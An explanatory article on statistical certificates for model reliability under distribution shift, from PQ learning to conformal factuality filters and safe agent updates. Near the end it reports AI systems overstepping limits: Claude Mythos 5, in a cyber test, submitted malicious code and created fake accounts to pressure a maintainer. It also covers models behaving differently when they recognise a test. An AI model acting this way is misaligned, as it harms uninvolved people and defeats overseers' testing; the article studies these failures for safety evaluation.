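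The true rule is a candidate in this search because it also fits the training data. If the model were wrong on many of the cases it answers, the true rule would give different answers on those cases, and the search would have continued. The system also declines few cases drawn from P, because it never declines a training example. This argument holds even if an adversary who knows the model picks the deployment cases.

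With n examples from each distribution, the share of wrong answers under Q is at most 2ε* and the share declined under P is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For d = 10 and δ = 5%, the bank would need about two million labelled files, and as many new applications, to prove a 5% limit on wrong answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, error plus rejection can't shrink faster than √(d/n), so no algorithm could reduce this requirement by much in the worst case.

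The share of cases declined under Q can exceed the share declined under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, and it has no other limit. If all the old files came from salaried employees and all the new applications come from the self-employed, the system may decline every applicant. The bank would then meet its error limit but exceed its cost limit. Refusals can also fall mostly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where the training data under-represent some people, as in classifying gender from photographs, and prefer collecting more diverse data.

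The assumption of one exact rule suits some tasks better than lending. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of detecting illegal images, where legality depends only on the image, and note that the guarantee no longer applies if the law changes. In lending, two identical applicants can have different outcomes even in a stable economy. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of cases under both distributions, no learner can in general guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. When η is 5%, √η is about 22%.

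### Accepting or rejecting the whole sample

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposes a learner that accepts or rejects the deployment data as a whole. If it accepts, the model's error under Q is at most ε with high probability. The learner must also accept, with high probability, when the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, which rules out a learner that rejects everything. It may still reject a harmless shift.

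One test suits a linear scoring rule. Suppose the training data determine the rule so precisely that only applicants with scores between 49.9 and 50.1 are in doubt. The learner counts the new applicants in that band. If they make up 1% of all new applicants, the model can be wrong about only around 1%, so the learner accepts.

A more general test compares moments, which are averages of features and of products of up to k features. If the moments of the new inputs match those of the training distribution, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels. The squared difference between two such polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution therefore nearly agree on the new inputs. With 100 features and products of up to four of them, the learner must check about 4.6 million averages.

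These tests assume nothing about Q, but they assume that the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, and the bank's incomes and debts don't. The basic version also assumes that a single rule in the class makes no errors under either P or Q. If no such rule exists, the guaranteed bound on error grows in proportion to the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that any single rule in the class can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this. The bank can't calculate that sum without outcomes from Q.

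### What this means for large neural networks

The alarms and the method of Bai and Jin work for a network of any size, because they use only its outputs and losses. The learning-theory guarantees depend on the class of rules. The VC dimension d of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. If d is one billion, the formula for PQ learning would require over 400 trillion labelled examples to limit wrong answers to 5%. Rejectron also needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and nobody can guarantee that training a large network will find it. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) notes that Kalai and Kanade later replaced this requirement with a weaker one. The weaker requirement still appears to be computationally hard to meet for some simple classes.

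The algorithms of Klivans and colleagues cover linear rules, intersections of linear rules, decision trees and shallow logical formulas. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) improves the algorithms for intersections. The 2023 paper also proves that certifying a model can be much harder than training it. For rules that mark out a convex region, ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in the square root of the number of features, while certification takes time exponential in the number of features.

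An engineer can still use the idea behind Rejectron by training several networks on the same data and declining inputs on which they disagree. But Rejectron's proof requires a search through every rule in the class, and a few networks trained in the same way may all make the same mistake.

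## Do the guarantees hold for language models and agents?

Most of the proofs carry over to language models unchanged because they use only a model's outputs and losses. Examples include the proofs for token cost certificates, MultiRisk's filters, and separate error limits for easy and hard questions. But free text raises a new problem because nobody can list every possible answer and put the plausible ones in a prediction set. Keeping the calibration data similar to later data is also harder when users react to the system, agents act on the world, and a model may detect a test.

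### Deleting claims until the rest are correct

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, handle free text by treating an answer as the set of statements that imply it, so a vaguer answer is a larger prediction set. If the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, the set for "Kentucky" includes every more specific answer within the state, such as the name of a farm. The answer is correct exactly when its set contains the truth. An answer that claims nothing corresponds to the set of all statements, so a system can always make its answer vague enough to be correct.

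The system makes an answer vaguer by deleting claims. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims, each of which gets a confidence score. The system deletes the claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new answer. To calibrate the threshold, people check the claims in the answers to n questions and find, for each answer, the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. The system then uses split conformal prediction to choose one of these n thresholds. If a new question is exchangeable with those n questions, the remaining claims in its answer are all true with probability at least 1 − α.

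Suppose an answer contains claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the third is false. The threshold for this answer is just above 0.6, which removes the false claim but also the true claim with a score of 0.3. Better scores don't change the guarantee, but they keep more of the text. One of the two most useful scores in the tests came from asking GPT-4 for five more answers and counting how many of them contained the claim.

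Fewer than a third of the short biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share of answers free of false claims from 78% to 93% by deleting about a quarter of the claims. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages are out of date, but the theorem applies to any model.

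Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 answers per dataset by hand and calibrated on half of them. With 25 answers and a target of 80%, the true share of correct answers has a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points across calibration samples.

A filtered answer can also be true but useless. When GPT-4 was asked for the sum of i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, it got the second term wrong and answered 3i. The filter removed the wrong sum and kept the correct values of the other two terms, so the user was left without an answer. At the extreme, the filter deletes everything, and an empty answer counts as correct. If a system meets an 80% target but 30 of every 100 answers are empty, as few as 50 of the other 70 (71%) may be correct.

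Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets produced many empty answers, even though the models had reference texts containing the information needed. They also found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

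### What later methods improved

The original guarantee holds on average over all questions, so it may fail on one topic and be too strict on another. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, adapt the threshold to the question. When a strict guarantee would require deleting too much text, their method offers a weaker one. They also train the scoring function so that the filter keeps more text.

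Chains of reasoning need a different rule, because a step may make no sense once the filter has deleted the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to these chains, accounting for how steps depend on each other. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution from which the model draws its answers, so that the model writes a complete answer within a region of high confidence and nothing has to be deleted.

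A user may also prefer a long answer with a few errors to a short one with none. A limit on the share of false claims would allow this, but the share can rise as the filter becomes stricter, because the filter may delete true claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) handles losses that can rise in this way by starting at the most cautious threshold and relaxing it until the average loss would exceed the limit. Its theorem allows the average loss to exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much the threshold moves when one calibration case is replaced. On medical questions, the method stayed within its limits and kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test*.

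The guarantee for each of these filters covers only the system that produced its calibration data. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on hand-labelled examples from GPT-4 and applied it to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The share of correct answers fell below some of the targets, most clearly in mathematics.

A model's outputs can stop matching its calibration data even when the model and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied two settings after calibration: temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and quantization, which is how coarsely its weights are rounded. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests that kept the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the systems were after the settings changed. A provider that compresses its model to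 save money should therefore recalibrate it.

### Fine-tuning with a safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses the Seldonian approach to build a guarantee into training. Developers often fine-tune a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Here, people judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, and two other models learn to score helpfulness and harm. The algorithm trains the language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score, plus a margin, below a limit. As with other Seldonian algorithms, the model must then pass a test on separate data. It passes if an upper bound on its average harm score is zero or less.

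Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. With the smallest, they ran the procedure 30 times with δ set to 10%, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. The runs resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Even 30 independent runs without a failure would show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 9.5%, just under the promised 10%.

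In a single run at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, broke the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

The guarantee covers the learned harm score, which may differ from actual harm. The harm model learns only from comparisons between answers, and adding the same number to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged, so they can't establish that zero marks the border between harmful and harmless. The limit also applies only to the average. If 99 answers score −5 and one scores +100, the average is about −4, and the model passes. Like the guarantees for the Seldonian regressions that predicted student grades, this version's guarantee is only approximate, because its test assumes a bell curve.

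### When another model supplies the labels

Many developers use a language model as the judge because human labels are slow and expensive. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem works with any judge, including experts, crowd workers and automated fact checkers, but it limits only how often that judge would find a false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge and compared its labels with human ones.

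Suppose the bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. If people check some of the answers, the bank can turn a limit on how often the judge rejects answers into a limit on real errors. An answer is wrong only if the judge rejects it or wrongly accepts it, so the true error rate is at most the sum of those two rates. For example, the bank has proved that the judge rejects at most 5% of answers, and people check 300 random answers and find none that the judge wrongly accepted. By the 3/n rule, wrong acceptances make up at most 1% of answers, so the true error rate is at most 6%. Each of the two limits has some chance of being wrong, and the chance that the 6% limit is wrong is at most the sum of those chances.

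People have to check answers from the final model. If developers train a model to score well with a judge, it may learn to write the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a sample taken before that training wouldn't contain such answers.

### Users who adapt to the system

People learn which requests a chatbot refuses and rephrase them, and they can share a phrasing that works. Chittepu and colleagues warn that this can weaken their guarantee, because it assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use.

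The margins for a limited shift don't help much. Suppose the bank has proved that its assistant reveals private account details in at most 0.1% of conversations, and people trying to defeat it account for at most 2% of later conversations. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance is at most 2%, so the limit on leaks rises to 2.1%. The bank can't use a limit on the density ratio either, because a newly invented prompt may never have appeared in the old data.

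The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference would hold even for hostile prompts, but the method needs the correct answer after each one. It also limits only the long-run average error rate, so it doesn't rule out a single serious error, such as leaking a customer's details.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) aim for a narrower guarantee in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. Users often supply context, such as documents or worked examples, and bad context can make a model's answers worse. The method limits how much worse they are, on average, than the same model's answers without context. Misleading context does most of its damage in a model's later layers, so the system answers as soon as an intermediate layer is confident enough. If no layer reaches that confidence, the system ignores the context. The method uses *Learn then Test* to set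 the required confidence.

This guarantee assumes that users supply the same mix of contexts as in the calibration data. Suppose half of those contexts were helpful and half were harmful. The error rate could then rise by 10 percentage points on the harmful ones and fall by 10 points on the helpful ones, with no change on average. An attacker who sends only harmful contexts would raise the error rate by the full 10 points.

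Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones to test the effect of false claims becoming more common. The share of correct answers fell sharply. When a quarter of the claims in the test data were replacements, calibrating on data with the same proportion of replacements brought the share back to the target, but many more answers were empty.

### Agents that change the data they meet

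An agent takes actions, such as sending messages or moving money, so changing the agent also changes the data. The old records show what happened when the old agent acted, and a new agent will act differently.

Conformal policy control uses the fact that an agent can know exactly how its own behaviour has changed. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Prinster and colleagues start with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is already below the limit, and a new policy π that should perform better. They combine the two by making the probability of each action a in situation x proportional to

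min(π(a|x), β·π₀(a|x)).

A small β gives almost the safe policy, and a large β gives the new one.

For example, the bank's assistant can either refund a disputed payment or pass the case to staff. Suppose the old policy refunds 10% of the time and the new one 60%, and a fifth of refunds break the bank's rules. The old policy then breaks the rules in 2% of cases and the new one in 12%. The limit on violations is 5%. With β at 4/3, the formula gives 0.133 for a refund and 0.4 for passing the case on. Scaling these values to sum to 1 gives a refund rate of 25%, and so a violation rate of exactly 5%.

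The bank can estimate this from the old policy's records. In 1,000 old cases, the assistant made 100 refunds, and 20 of them broke the rules. Refunds would be 2.5 times as common under the new policy, so each old refund gets a weight of 2.5, and the 20 violations count as 50 in 1,000. The method raises β from a low value and stops before the weighted risk exceeds the limit. It also adds an imaginary worst case, as conformal risk control does, so it would choose a slightly smaller β.

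If the loss is between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)·ε, where ε measures the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 1%, the bound is about 6%.

This weighting is more reliable than the one for covariate shift in the bank's loan applications, because the bank doesn't have to estimate the ratio from data. But the bank must start with a safe policy that has some chance of taking every action the new one might take. The situations also have to keep coming from the same distribution. If customers hear that the assistant gives refunds easily and start disputing more payments, the guarantee no longer applies. With several rounds of updates, the exact weights take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximation.

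In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of a molecular design problem. Without the method, the share of invalid proposals rose above 80%. The method kept that share near the chosen limits, and limits above 60% slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer trials. None of the experiments involved an agent that used tools or interacted with people.

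### Models that may recognise a test

The most serious mismatch arises if a model behaves differently when it identifies its situation as a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

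Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. They found that the model often concluded, with invalid reasoning, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

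A model could behave worse in a test than in use if it believes nothing in the test is real, and the test would then overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour for this reason, and the attacks on targets that the model described as real support them. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, reach a similar conclusion about an OpenAI model that attempted complete attacks in simulation more often than two earlier models did. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may explain some of this but does not remove the concern.

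The opposite error is more dangerous for a certificate. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could come from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause.

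Test results alone can't show whether a model will behave well in use, because a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test produce the same test data. The bank couldn't distinguish its two worlds for the same reason. A larger test would tighten the limit on the failure rate in tests but wouldn't limit the failure rate in use. Developers could instead calibrate on a random sample of real use, but they would have to release the model, at least to a few users, before they had the guarantee.

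### A self-updating agent with the wrong calibration data

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) shows in a simulation how a correctly proved guarantee can fail when a sample is unrepresentative. The guarantee covers a procedure for deciding which changes to keep when an agent rewrites its own prompts, memory or tools. An automatic evaluator compares each update with the current version on fresh cases. Because the evaluator may overrate updates, a more trustworthy reference, such as a panel of people, scores a separate calibration sample. The procedure subtracts the overrating found in that sample, plus margins for chance, from the measured gain, and accepts the update only if the remaining gain is at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

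The guarantee covers an unlimited series of updates, because the j-th update gets a share of the total failure probability proportional to 1/j². When the calibration sample was representative, the procedure accepted no harmful update in 3,000 simulated series under any of nine conditions. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25 and the procedure didn't correct for this, it accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 series.

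Lonkar then broke the assumption on purpose. Every update lowered true performance by 0.10, and the evaluator overrated it by 0.25, but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. The table shows the average calculation for the first update in a series, with 100,000 cases in each sample.

| | Representative calibration | Unrepresentative calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gain measured by the evaluator | 0.15 | 0.15 |
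| Overrating found in calibration | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Margins for chance | about 0.03 | about 0.03 |
| Lower limit on the true gain | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Decision | reject | accept |

With the unrepresentative sample, the procedure accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 series. More data would have made acceptance more certain, because the margins would shrink and the lower limit would approach 0.10. The simulation involved no real agent, and Lonkar chose the size of the mismatch, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

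The procedure also needs many cases when it works. By Lonkar's planning formula, reliably accepting a first update that beats the threshold by 0.1 takes about 85,000 cases for each measure of performance, and accepting the hundredth takes about 232,000. Most of these are calibration cases, which the reference must also score.

### Should a certificate decide a release?

Supporters can argue that such certificates are the soundest evidence available for deciding whether to release a model, since the usual alternative is a test score with no allowance for chance. Prinster and colleagues call an average guarantee the natural one for this decision, because the question is whether a system is safe across a population. The objection that a test may be unrepresentative also applies to plain test scores.

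Critics can reply that a certificate makes an unrepresentative test look more trustworthy than a plain score would. Lonkar, who proposes a certificate, also warns against "a numerically precise interval around a systematically invalid construct". In the simulation, the margins for chance were about 0.03, while the unrepresentative sample caused an error of 0.20. A 95% confidence level covers only the error from chance.

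The critics seem to be right about some failures but not others. The bank can sample its assistant's real conversations and have people check the answers, so a certificate for ordinary mistakes is good evidence, as long as the bank renews it when the model or its users change. A certificate that an agent won't attack other people's software is much weaker evidence. The agent may detect the test and behave differently, and by the 3/n rule even a representative test would need an impractical number of runs to rule out very rare attacks.

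For such failures, Souly and colleagues consider it increasingly critical to monitor agents and to sandbox them, which means keeping them away from outside systems. Lonkar likewise recommends that an update that passes the statistical test should first run with limited traffic and permissions. The developer can then restore the old version if something goes wrong, but this won't undo actions the agent has already taken outside the system, such as sending a payment.
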